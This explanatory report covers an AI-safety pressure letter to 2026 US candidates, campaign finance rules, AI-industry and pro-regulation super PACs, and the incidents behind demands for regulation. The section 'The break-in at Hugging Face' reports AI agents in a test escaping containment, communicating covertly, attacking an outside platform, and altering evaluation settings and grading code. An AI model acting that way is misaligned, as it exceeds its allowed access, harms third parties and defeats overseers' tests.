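# The Guardrails Action letter on AI safety to candidates in the 2026 US elections

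## What the letter was and how US groups put pressure on candidates

On 7 October 2026, 27 days before the congressional elections, a coalition of progressive groups called Guardrails Action sent politicians a letter about artificial intelligence. The coalition warned that politicians who did not commit to safety regulation would face "active, mobilized opposition", Gold reported in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (2026). On the same day, a different group with a similar name, the super PAC Guardrails Alliance, announced advertisements against candidates backed by the AI industry, according to Curi in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (2026). A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.

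### What was at stake on 3 November

Voters were choosing all 435 members of the House of Representatives and about a third of the 100 senators. Republicans controlled both chambers before the vote, with 53 Senate seats to 47 and a House majority of only a few seats. Whatever force a threat like the coalition's has comes from such narrow margins, because a few thousand votes in a handful of close districts could decide which party controls the House.

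New members of Congress take their seats on 3 January 2027. Until then the outgoing Congress can meet in a lame-duck session, the weeks after an election when members who have lost or are retiring can still vote on laws. Any bill that has not passed by the end of that period lapses, and its sponsors have to start again. A challenger's pledge was therefore a promise about 2027, whereas campaigners could test a sitting member's pledge within weeks. *Tell Congress*, a petition from the youth-led advocacy group Design It For Us, calls for AI safety legislation before 2027.

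### How an outside group leans on a candidate

For example, an invented group, Audit First, might want an invented House candidate, Pat Lowell, to back compulsory audits of AI models. The group's cheapest option is to send her a letter and a pledge. It can ask her anything about policy, publish her answer or report that she gave none, and still spend money on the race later. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, does not treat a candidate's reply to a policy question as collusion. According to the FEC's *Making independent expenditures*, this protection ends if her reply discusses her campaign's plans, projects, activities or needs.

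To do much more than write letters, Audit First needs a legal form. A common choice is a 501(c)(4) organization, a nonprofit that is named after a section of the tax code and exists to promote "social welfare". The IRS, the federal tax agency, lets such a group make lobbying its primary activity. Charities may lobby only a little and may not campaign at all, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025). A 501(c)(4) may also work for or against candidates, as long as this is not its primary activity, and it may owe tax on what it spends on this. One real example in AI policy is Public First Action, a bipartisan 501(c)(4) with several PACs attached, which had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

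Suppose Lowell refuses to sign, and Audit First wants to run an ad that reads "Vote against Pat Lowell". Paying for the ad would be an independent expenditure, which is spending on a message that expressly urges the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate and is not planned with any candidate or party, or made at their request or suggestion. There is no limit on such spending, but an individual can give a candidate only $3,500 directly per election in 2025–26, according to PolicyRisk, a reference site on US law.

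Small changes in wording can determine whether a message is an independent expenditure. Under the FEC's test, "Tell Pat Lowell to back AI audits" is not one unless a reasonable person could read it only as a call to defeat her. Audit First's private intent is irrelevant.

Audit First wants to spend most of its money on beating Lowell, but the limit on election work restricts this, so it also sets up a super PAC. Super PACs date from 2010, when a federal appeals court struck down limits on contributions to groups that make only independent expenditures, according to USAFacts' *Super PAC definition*. A super PAC may take unlimited money from individuals, companies, unions and other PACs, but may not give federal candidates cash, goods, services or coordinated advertising. Under the rules in the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*, Audit First's new committee must register within ten days of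 raising or spending more than $1,000 in a calendar year.

Coordination is easier to fall into than the word suggests. The FEC applies a test with three parts, and an ad has to meet all of them:

- Someone other than the candidate or party pays for at least part of it.
- Its content falls into one of several categories. A call to elect or defeat a candidate qualifies, and so does a public ad in a House candidate's own district that merely refers to her within 90 days of her election.
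- The payer and a campaign or party have had one of the kinds of contact on the FEC's list.

The two sides can meet the third part without agreeing on anything. A request or suggestion from the campaign is enough. So is a substantial discussion in which the campaign conveys plans or needs that matter to the ad, or a shared consultant who passes on such information. Because Audit First is working against Lowell, the risk lies in talking to her opponent. If the opponent's staff help plan the attack ads, the ads count as a contribution to the opponent, which a super PAC may not make. Audit First can safely use information from the opponent's public website, but that does not excuse an ad it makes at the opponent's request.

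On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their candidates, a ruling the FEC described in *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). The ruling left existing restrictions on other coordinated spending in place, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination*.

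### What the public learns about the money

Every independent expenditure must carry the name of the group that paid for it, but a 501(c)(4) generally keeps its donors' names from the public. Since 2020, it has not had to report those names routinely to the IRS either, as Inside Political Law's *Reporting donors names to IRS no longer required for certain nonprofits* (2020) explains. The group must still keep a record of the names in case the IRS examines it.

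Election spending brings some of this into the open, on a timetable that tightens as the vote approaches. The FEC's *48-hour reports for independent expenditure filers* covers nonprofits, and separate FEC guidance applies the same deadline to political committees. After the 20th day before an election, which in 2026 was 14 October, a faster 24-hour deadline takes over, according to PolicyRisk. There is also a rule for television and radio ads that name a candidate shortly before an election without urging a vote. Lawyers call these electioneering communications, and the FEC's *Making electioneering communications* excludes internet ads from them. For Audit First in the autumn of 2026 the duties would have been these:

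| What Audit First pays for | Report to the FEC | Donors the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| A letter and pledge asking Lowell for her position | None | None |
| Online ad by the nonprofit: "Tell Pat Lowell to back AI audits" | None | None |
| The same ad on broadcast, cable or satellite, from 4 September | Within 24 hours, once such ads pass $10,000 in the year | Some donors of $1,000 or more |
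| "Vote against Pat Lowell", from the nonprofit | Within 48 hours for $10,000 or more, through 14 October; within 24 hours for $1,000 or more after that | Those who gave over $200 to influence elections |
| "Vote against Pat Lowell", from the super PAC | The same deadlines | Those who gave over $200, for any purpose |

The 24-hour and 48-hour reports on independent expenditures list the ads but not the donors. Under the guidance that the FEC (2018) issued after losing a court case, a nonprofit names its election donors in a quarterly report. A nonprofit that runs an ad in October therefore doesn't have to name the donors behind it until after 31 December, when the winner is about to take office. Someone who gave Audit First a million dollars for its general work may never be named, although the Congressional Research Service's *Donor Disclosure* (2018) noted that campaign practitioners disagreed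 about exactly whom a group had to name.

That court case concerned Crossroads GPS, a 501(c)(4) with ties to a Republican super PAC, which reported more than $6 million of independent expenditures in Ohio's 2012 Senate race without naming any donors for them. The rule at the time required a group to name only people who had given toward the specific expenditure it was reporting, which donors rarely did. A federal judge threw out the rule in 2018.

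The Congressional Research Service pointed to three routes that remained open. A nonprofit can give its money to a super PAC, which then buys the ads. It can accept funds from limited liability companies, which have no donors in the ordinary sense. Or it can switch to ads that name a candidate without asking for a vote. The first route probably matters most to anyone reading a super PAC's filings. For example, Audit First's super PAC could truthfully report Audit First as its only donor. Super Lawyers' *How To Form a Super PAC* similarly notes that a company's name on a donor list often conceals who is behind the company.

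The FEC could not enforce these rules in 2026 because it lacked a quorum. It has six seats and needs four commissioners for a quorum, which it lost on 1 May 2025. In *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (2026), Broussard, the commission's chair, wrote that it could no longer resolve enforcement cases, make rules or issue advisory opinions. Only two commissioners remained by the day of the Guardrails Action letter, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026). By early December the gap had reached 19 months and dozens of complaints looked likely to end in dismissal, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026). FEC staff kept receiving and publishing reports throughout, so the public could still look up what groups said they had spent, but the commission could not resolve a complaint that an ad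 was secretly coordinated.

### What "AI safety regulation" can mean

A candidate who tells Audit First that she supports AI regulation has not yet said much.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Safety bills usually apply to the few companies that build such models, not the many businesses that only use AI. California took this approach in September 2025 with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act requires developers to adopt transparency, safety and accountability measures, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025).

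Binding safety standards are requirements that a government sets and can enforce by law. A regulator can act against a company that breaks one, whereas a company that breaks its own voluntary policy risks embarrassment and perhaps the loss of some customers. Between the two are laws that require a company to publish a safety plan but let it decide what the plan contains. A politician who votes for such a law can accurately say that she voted to regulate AI.

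Independent evaluation is testing or auditing of a model, or of its developer, by a party that the developer does not control. Proposals differ over what should follow a bad result. Design It For Us wants auditors embedded in the companies, outside evaluators, and regulators who can block dangerous models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that more than 60 allies of President Trump, including Steve Bannon, asked him in May 2026 to test and approve the most powerful models before release. Under either plan, a failed test could keep a model off the market. An audit without that power behind it produces a report, which may be useful but cannot block a release by itself.

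### Why preemption divides people who want AI rules

Federal preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can write an AI law as a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or as a ceiling, which cancels stricter state rules. It can also cancel state rules and replace them with very little, and most of the dispute is about that possibility.

Supporters of preemption argue that state rules hinder innovation, and a developer facing fifty different sets of state rules has a real complaint. According to Axios, the prevailing view inside the White House in May 2026 went further: America would win the AI race by keeping regulation light and overriding most state AI laws.

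Opponents of preemption worry about losing state protections with nothing adequate to replace them. In a November 2025 letter opposing a moratorium on state AI laws and a proposed executive order on preemption, Matsui (2025), a Democratic member of the House from California, objected to freezing state safeguards while there were no meaningful federal protections. She also argued that clear rules help innovation because they give people confidence and certainty. The second argument could also support preemption, since one national rulebook would provide certainty too, but the first is harder to answer. JURIST reported that state attorneys general were also concerned that states might lose the ability to respond quickly to new risks. The Senate had already rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation by 99 votes to 1.

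The idea returned in narrower form in June 2026, in a discussion draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would have barred states for three years from writing or enforcing laws on the development of AI models, according to State Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the opposition with an Ohio Republican, and their letter had signatures from 42 states. The advocacy group Demand Progress organized another letter with more than 130 civil society groups, which described the Obernolte-Trahan bill more broadly, as a ban on states regulating AI. Both sides included a Republican and a Democrat, so a candidate's party was a poor guide to their position.

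General statements of support were not much better. Curi reported that Leading the Future, the AI industry's main super PAC, says it supports federal regulation, and Guardrails Alliance was buying ads against candidates Leading the Future had backed. Pat Lowell could sign a pledge for "national AI audits", then vote for a bill that created a weak federal audit and overrode a stronger one in her own state. That vote would not break the pledge unless Audit First had written it to cover preemption.

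## Industry super PACs and the founding of Guardrails Alliance, August 2025 to June 2026

The AI industry organized for the 2026 elections well before its critics did. Its main super PAC, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised support. Its best-known backers were OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI. Fortune (2025) also named as backers the AI software company Perplexity, the investor Ron Conway, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. The group was run by Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a Democratic one. They planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Legislators in New York and California had gone further than most toward laws on frontier models.

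### A method from the crypto industry

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes Fairshake's method as raising a huge fund to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules and reward allies in both parties. In 2024 Fairshake's network spent about $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and he lost. The two groups were also linked through Vlasto, who had advised Fairshake, and Andreessen Horowitz, one of Fairshake's largest donors.

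Leading the Future works in both parties through two affiliated super PACs, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. It gave each $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The group's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Axios that it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". When the group launched, Fortune reported that it also aimed to counter the case for regulation made by well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both warned about the risks of more powerful AI.

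Leading the Future says it supports federal regulation of AI. Its critics at the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, say it also supports federal preemption of state AI laws. These positions are compatible, since a weak national law that overrode state laws would leave developers with fewer rules to follow.

### How much money, and whose

Published totals for Leading the Future vary widely. In June 2026, The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026) put its funds at more than $100 million. A month later, American Promise (2026), a group that wants limits on political spending, cited a Politico report that Leading the Future had raised $75 million. Curi put the figure at more than $140 million by 7 October.

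These figures fall by a quarter in a month and then almost double, probably because some are totals of money promised and others are totals of money received. Some may also include affiliated groups that others leave out.

The two kinds of count give different figures for Brockman's own contribution. *Robo-Trump*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, lists him at $50 million in a table that includes pledges for 2025. *Who's behind it*, a page on a website in the name of Guardrails Alliance, lists him and his wife Anna as giving $25 million together. In the autumn Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation. All three figures would be right if he had pledged $50 million and delivered half, but none of these sources confirms that.

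The same page attributes more than $75 million to Andreessen Horowitz and its co-founder Marc Andreessen. This figure is less certain because the page comes from an opponent, the site may be an unfinished draft, and it calls Brockman OpenAI's former president when he still held the job. Together, the $75 million and the Brockmans' $25 million would also exceed the total Leading the Future had raised by July, by Politico's count.

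In *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge*, Public Citizen found that companies in crypto, AI, online betting and the wider technology industry had spent $294 million on the 2026 federal elections by the time of its count, 57% of all the corporate election spending it could find for the cycle.

### Candidates who never see an ad

Most candidates never faced an ad from Leading the Future, but the group could still affect what they said.

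Pat Lowell, the invented House candidate, is now deciding whether to campaign for compulsory AI audits. Leading the Future had $31 million at the end of June 2026, according to Axios. It had spent more than $7 million on its most expensive House race, so it could afford about four more races at that level. With 435 House seats on the ballot, the chance that it would pick Lowell's race is around one in a hundred.

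If Lowell is picked as a target, though, the ads could overwhelm her campaign. Alex Bores, the New York Democrat targeted in that expensive race, had raised $2.87 million himself by the time Think Big had spent $6.3 million against him, according to the newsletter writer Molly White. A cautious campaign manager would tell Lowell to talk about rents instead of AI. This would avoid almost all of the risk, and she would lose little unless AI would have won her many votes.

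A super PAC that spends money on a few races can therefore keep candidates in other races silent without spending anything on them. It has to spend publicly against a candidate from time to time, or others will stop believing the threat. The reports that super PACs file with the FEC don't show this silence, so spending totals can understate a group's influence.

In the Financial Times' *Democrats fear Big Tech lobby groups as AI fight looms*, Alex Jacquez, head of policy at the progressive group Groundwork Collaborative, described a "chilling effect" on campaigns in 2026. With the prospect of $20 million in hostile spending, he said, in many cases "it is going to be easier to say nothing". Mark Kelly, an Arizona senator who was raising money for Democrats around the country, agreed that AI money was having an impact. Both men belong to the side that was raising less money, and their claims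 are hard to prove because a candidate who never mentions AI may be afraid of Leading the Future or may simply have other priorities.

The Guardrails Action letter of October relied on the same mechanism in reverse. Its warning of "active, mobilized opposition" could influence a candidate only if the candidate expected that opposition to materialize.

### The request to disavow

On 15 April 2026 the Tech Oversight Project and 13 other organizations sent a letter asking Democratic members of Congress to reject a recent endorsement from the super PAC Leading the Future. The Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026) named five of the members: Representatives Clarke, Gottheimer, Gomez, Liccardo and Subramanyam. The other signatories worked on children's online safety, disability rights, AI safety and oversight of technology companies.

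The letter appealed mainly to party loyalty. It told the Democrats that Leading the Future had received over $50 million from allies of President Trump at the top of OpenAI, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz. It also objected to preemption, which it said would cancel state laws that protect children and workers.

Disavowing the group would have been mostly symbolic. A super PAC does not need a candidate's consent to run ads for her, and she cannot return the money because she never receives it. The signatories wanted a public statement because they thought it would send "a powerful signal". The letter included no consequences for the five if they kept quiet, and there is no sign that any of them replied in public. In October, when Guardrails Alliance bought ads against Gomez, he, at least, was still on the list of candidates backed by Leading the Future.

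### Public First and Anthropic's $20 million

By then, supporters of regulation also had substantial funding. Public First, a bipartisan network, started a few months after Leading the Future to counter it. Two former House members, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, founded the network. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, has three PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First PAC. The organizers told Axios that each dollar they raised carried the message that "no elected official will stand alone", which directly addresses the fear that keeps candidates like Lowell quiet.

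The largest known gift came from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI that develops the AI model Claude. It gave Public First Action $20 million in early 2026 and had added nothing by the end of June. Anthropic gave the money to educate the public about AI policy and barred its use for political purposes, a spokesman said in an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat.

This condition probably matters less than it sounds, because about three-quarters of the more than $80 million that Public First Action had raised came from other donors. If Anthropic's gift pays for the public education, more of the other money can go to elections. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC. The nonprofit does not publish its donors, but Carson has said they include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X.

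Some money from Anthropic's staff went into elections more directly. Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million in the same quarter, much of it from the company's executives and employees, and transferred $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million.

So not all of the AI industry's election money is against regulation. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors, including both OpenAI and Anthropic. The center, which wants stricter campaign finance laws, has a fair reason to combine them, because it objects to a very small group of rich companies and people dominating the debate, whichever side they take. A voter who wants to know whether the money will lead to stronger or weaker AI laws has to separate the two networks.

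According to the article on Lieu's site, both networks support some guardrails and overlap on protecting children online. They differ more over preemption. In July 2026, Public First Action announced ads supporting Republicans who had helped keep preemption out of the annual defense bill.

### The launch of Guardrails Alliance

Guardrails Alliance launched on 18 June 2026, ten months after Leading the Future. Its organizers presented it as a group for tech workers, labor unions and parents. The Next Web, citing the New York Times, reported that it had about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million for the 2026 elections.

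Its two organizers came from progressive politics. Shaunna Thomas co-founded UltraViolet, a women's rights group known for public pressure campaigns against companies. Leah Hunt-Hendrix co-founded Solidaire and Way to Win, two networks that wealthy progressives use to fund movements and campaigns.

Thomas conceded from the start that they would not outspend the industry, telling the Times, "This is not about matching them dollar for dollar." She wanted to offer a "political home" to people who feared that opponents of AI regulation were trying to buy elections. She also described a purpose much broader than AI safety, saying in remarks that Blavity reproduced that people could still stop an "autocratic takeover of the Trump administration and the tech sector".

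That language sets Guardrails Alliance apart from Public First, which needs Republican support. A Republican who wants strict testing of frontier models could comfortably accept help from Defending Our Values PAC, but would find it hard to welcome an endorsement from a group that talks about the president this way. Guardrails Alliance could, however, reach people who had grievances besides AI safety, such as the tech workers who had spent the year organizing against contracts with ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, and against the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

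The fullest statement of the group's mission comes from the same website that profiles Leading the Future's donors, so the doubts about that site apply here too. Guardrails Alliance's *Who we are* sets out three tasks:

- Publish the networks of donors behind deregulation, and name the politicians and PACs involved.
- Support candidates at every level who will pass meaningful AI safety rules and resist pressure from tech money.
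- Build a grassroots coalition of workers, parents and advocates.

The wording may have changed before the group settled on an official version. The substance matches other reports. Axios describes a group that campaigns for robust AI safety regulation and workers' rights, and against AI billionaires' efforts to buy elections. Only the second task depends on a super PAC's power to spend without limit, since the other two are ordinary advocacy and comparatively cheap.

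### Five days to a primary in New York

Guardrails Alliance's first contest was the Democratic primary on 23 June in New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan, where Jerry Nadler was retiring. Early voting had already begun when the group launched. It bought $250,000 of ads for Alex Bores, a state assembly member and former engineer.

Both sides had obvious reasons to fight over Bores. He wrote New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to disclose their safety protocols, and he made regulating technology a main part of his campaign. One of his ads featured the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who, by his family's account, took his own life after talking to ChatGPT for months. By beating Bores, Leading the Future could warn other state legislators thinking of writing such a law and then running for Congress.

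| Spender | Position on Bores | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big (Leading the Future's network) | Against | $6.3 million, some time before the vote | White |
| Leading the Future's network as a whole | Against | More than $7 million by 19 June | The Next Web |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First's network) | For | About $3.5 million, some time before the vote | White |
| Guardrails Alliance | For | $250,000 by 19 June | The Next Web |
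| Both large networks together | For and against | $21.3 million, final count | Sledge |

The final total is more than twice what White found earlier, so much of the money arrived late or was reported late. It is about 42% of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all 2026 primaries. Leading the Future's network spent at least 28 times as much as Guardrails Alliance in the same race.

Another wealthy supporter, the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, gave $3.5 million to a separate committee that backed Bores. The contest therefore does not fit the story of ordinary people against tech money very well, as The Next Web noted at the time.

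Bores lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow assembly member and former aide to Nadler. It is hard to say how much the ads contributed to his loss. The field also included Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and the lawyer George Conway, and voters had many reasons unrelated to AI to choose among them. Axios judged in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

The cause of the defeat may not matter much for deterrence. Legislators elsewhere saw a candidate who had written an AI safety law lose after opponents spent millions of dollars attacking him. They also saw millions spent in his defense, mostly by Public First. Guardrails Alliance entered the race too late and spent too little to show how much its support could help a candidate.

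### The filings and the missing $4 million

Super PACs had to report their finances for the second quarter, which ended a week after the primary. Guardrails Alliance had nearly $400,000 in cash on 30 June, according to Axios. Twelve days earlier, it had said it had about $5 million at its disposal.

The ads for Bores account for only $250,000 of the gap. The group may have spent more on other things, but $4 million is a lot to spend in twelve days on one late ad campaign and a launch. It seems more likely that most of the $5 million was in pledges that donors had not yet paid, or in another organization's account. Leading the Future's pledges and receipts also seem to differ, but it had $31 million in the bank.

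The group's reports to the FEC can also show who funded it, though only for money it had actually received. Blavity called Guardrails Alliance a grassroots organization, and the group's website contrasts its members' voices with "any billionaire's checkbook". Readers could easily take this to mean that small donors fund it. Raising $5 million in gifts of $200 would take 25,000 donors, but unions and senior engineers can give far more than $200 each. Axios reported the balance without a list of donors. On the public evidence, the description of Guardrails Alliance as a group of tech workers, unions and parents comes only from the group itself. That evidence neither supports nor contradicts the claim that it runs on small donations.

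### Guardrails Alliance and Guardrails Action

If another organization held some of the money, Guardrails Action would be a natural candidate. Campaigners often pair a super PAC with a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, and the nonprofit often has "Action" in its name, as Public First Action does. Both Guardrails groups are progressive and want AI safety regulation. The timing of their press coverage may also point to a connection. Semafor published Gold's exclusive on the Guardrails Action letter at 4:53 a.m. Eastern time on 7 October, and Axios published Curi's exclusive on the Guardrails Alliance ads seven minutes later.

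All of that is circumstantial. Gold's story attributes the letter to Guardrails Action and Curi's attributes the ads to Guardrails Alliance, but neither states a connection between the two groups. The website in the super PAC's name carries the notice "Paid for by Guardrails Alliance" and does not mention Guardrails Action. No available filing or statement shows that the groups share staff, money or a legal parent, and none rules it out. It is therefore unclear whether the $1.2 million Guardrails Alliance committed to its October ads backed the letter's threat.

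## AI incidents and growing demands for rules, June to September 2026

On 18 June 2026, the day Guardrails Alliance launched, more than 130 civil society groups asked the leaders of both parties in Congress to reject the Obernolte-Trahan bill and its three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) lists the service workers' union SEIU, Public Citizen, Common Cause and the Center for Biological Diversity among the signatories. UltraViolet Action, part of the network that Shaunna Thomas of Guardrails Alliance co-founded, also signed.

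The groups rejected the common complaint about a patchwork of conflicting state rules, writing that the patchwork "has not materialized" because states had passed very few regulatory bills and had deliberately harmonized them. This was mostly true for frontier models, since New York had based its RAISE Act on California's law. But Illinois went further in 2026 by requiring outside audits, so some differences between states were starting to appear.

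Demand Progress concentrated on harms to ordinary people. Its policy adviser, Colin McGlynn, cited chatbots that had flirted with children and pushed minors toward suicide, pornographic deepfakes of women and girls, and the use of AI in decisions about health, jobs and the military. He did not mention AI systems escaping their developers' control, the danger behind most of the demands that followed in August and September.

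### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. The agents escaped the environment OpenAI meant to keep them in, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

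METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test calculated their scores, rather than to steal the answers. METR had to infer this motive, so the finding is less certain than the numbers. If it is right, the agents attacked an outside company because they were trying to do well on a test, not out of hostility toward it.

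According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers on 19 July by building on other agents' work. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

OpenAI called the break-in by its agents a "warning shot". On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, 2026). It also slowed the release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "critical" level on the company's own scale of cybersecurity capability.

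OpenAI also had no formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, told Axios in September that he wanted one and that the lack of it was "the big issue". In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

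### Sanders asks three companies to pause

In August Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asking them to pause AI development. He pointed out that each company had promised to stop or pause if its systems became too risky to control, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause*. Sanders argued that the companies were still racing ahead although humans had already lost control of some systems. All three had reported incidents in which models went rogue, and researchers had used AI to develop new viruses.

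Sanders warned that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the three executives did not. Axios wrote that AI legislation led by a progressive was unlikely to pass in that Congress, and that investigations and subpoenas were more realistic if Democrats won back at least one chamber in November.

Possible Democratic presidential candidates avoided a direct answer when reporters asked them about Sanders' proposed pause on AI and about a moratorium on AI data centers, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026).

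The Trump administration opposed a pause outright. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September. This is a serious objection to a pause by three American companies, but a weaker one to an international agreement. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked for something closer to the latter when they called on the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development.

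### A pacing agreement and a resignation

As OpenAI unveiled Astra, three state lawmakers who had each written their state's law on frontier models, Senator Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". The leading developers would negotiate limits on the pace of development until safety research caught up, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Wiener's office.

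Independent third parties would verify that the companies kept to the agreement. The plan depends on this verification, because a company that slows down has to trust that its rivals are not secretly speeding up. The lawmakers presented the framework as something the companies could start immediately, not as a replacement for state, federal or international action.

The proposal would not have forced any company to join or to stay. Bessent's objection applies here too, since a pact among American developers would not bind Chinese ones. An agreement to slow work may also violate antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce.

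On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the company because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. He accused both of "gambling with our lives" and racing toward AI that could improve itself.

Several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. Two days before the resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

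Hubinger's 10% figure is a personal estimate, and he judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Outsiders have no good way to check the estimate. But the statements made it harder to dismiss demands for regulation as coming from people who did not understand the technology.

They did not commit the companies to anything. Bores complained on X that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in several states, including Massachusetts, that would require outside audits.

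### The letter to the Senate of 16 September

A week after the resignation, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, held a conference in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly. The speakers and guests included Sanders, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the actor Ashley Judd. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for a ban on AI systems "too powerful for humans to control", a preview of the bill he and Sanders were about to introduce. He also attacked Leading the Future by name. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) described enthusiasm at the conference for taking on the industry but no clear route to concrete action.

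The next day, 16 September, 20 organizations and five individuals sent the Senate a more practical set of demands. They addressed their letter to the Republican leader, John Thune, the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and all other senators, who were then working on a federal framework for AI. The text, which ARI (2026), short for Americans for Responsible Innovation, published, sets three minimum requirements:

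1. The government, and not AI companies, must have the power to set safety standards for advanced AI, and those standards must be mandatory, binding and enforceable.
2. Developers must undergo substantive, transparent and independent evaluations, which cover their development of AI as well as the finished models.
3. Federal rules must be a strong floor, so that states keep the right to add further rules of their own.

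The signatories' main argument for the first requirement was that the companies could not be trusted to write their own rules. They wrote that the most advanced systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", and cited the summer's incidents and the accounts of several whistleblowers. They also accused companies of releasing products that endangered users and of hiding some facts about losing control of unreleased models. The letter does not name a company or describe any incident in detail.

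The signatories made a stronger case for independent evaluation. AI companies had recently volunteered to give outsiders more information. The signatories called this a step forward, but wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". For example, METR could investigate the Hugging Face break-in only because it had access to information about what the agents had done. A law could make such access a right, which would matter most when a company wanted to hide something.

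The Hugging Face case shows why the demand to evaluate development matters. The agents broke out during a test, so a check required only before a company sold a model could have come too late. The signatories asked for more examination of models before companies deployed them "both internally and externally". Internal deployment means that a company's own staff or systems use a model that is not available to the public.

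The third requirement would close the loophole in Pat Lowell's invented pledge, which did not cover preemption. Industry would presumably resist this requirement the most, because developers would still face different rules in different states even after Congress had acted.

The letter does not specify which agency should write the standards, how powerful a model must be before they apply, or what should happen when a model fails an evaluation. It mentions whistleblower protections and further rules for children's chatbots only as other measures that deserve attention. This vagueness may have helped the letter attract support, since groups that disagree about whether a regulator should be able to block a model could all sign it.

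Signatories came from several parts of politics and from different campaigns:

- Consumer and good-government groups included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and Issue One.
- Demand Progress Action and the Tech Oversight Project had already campaigned against preemption or against Leading the Future.
- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and FAR.AI work on the risks of advanced AI.
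- Common Sense Media and Design It For Us campaign about technology and young people.
- The Institute for Family Studies is a conservative research group that promotes marriage and family life.

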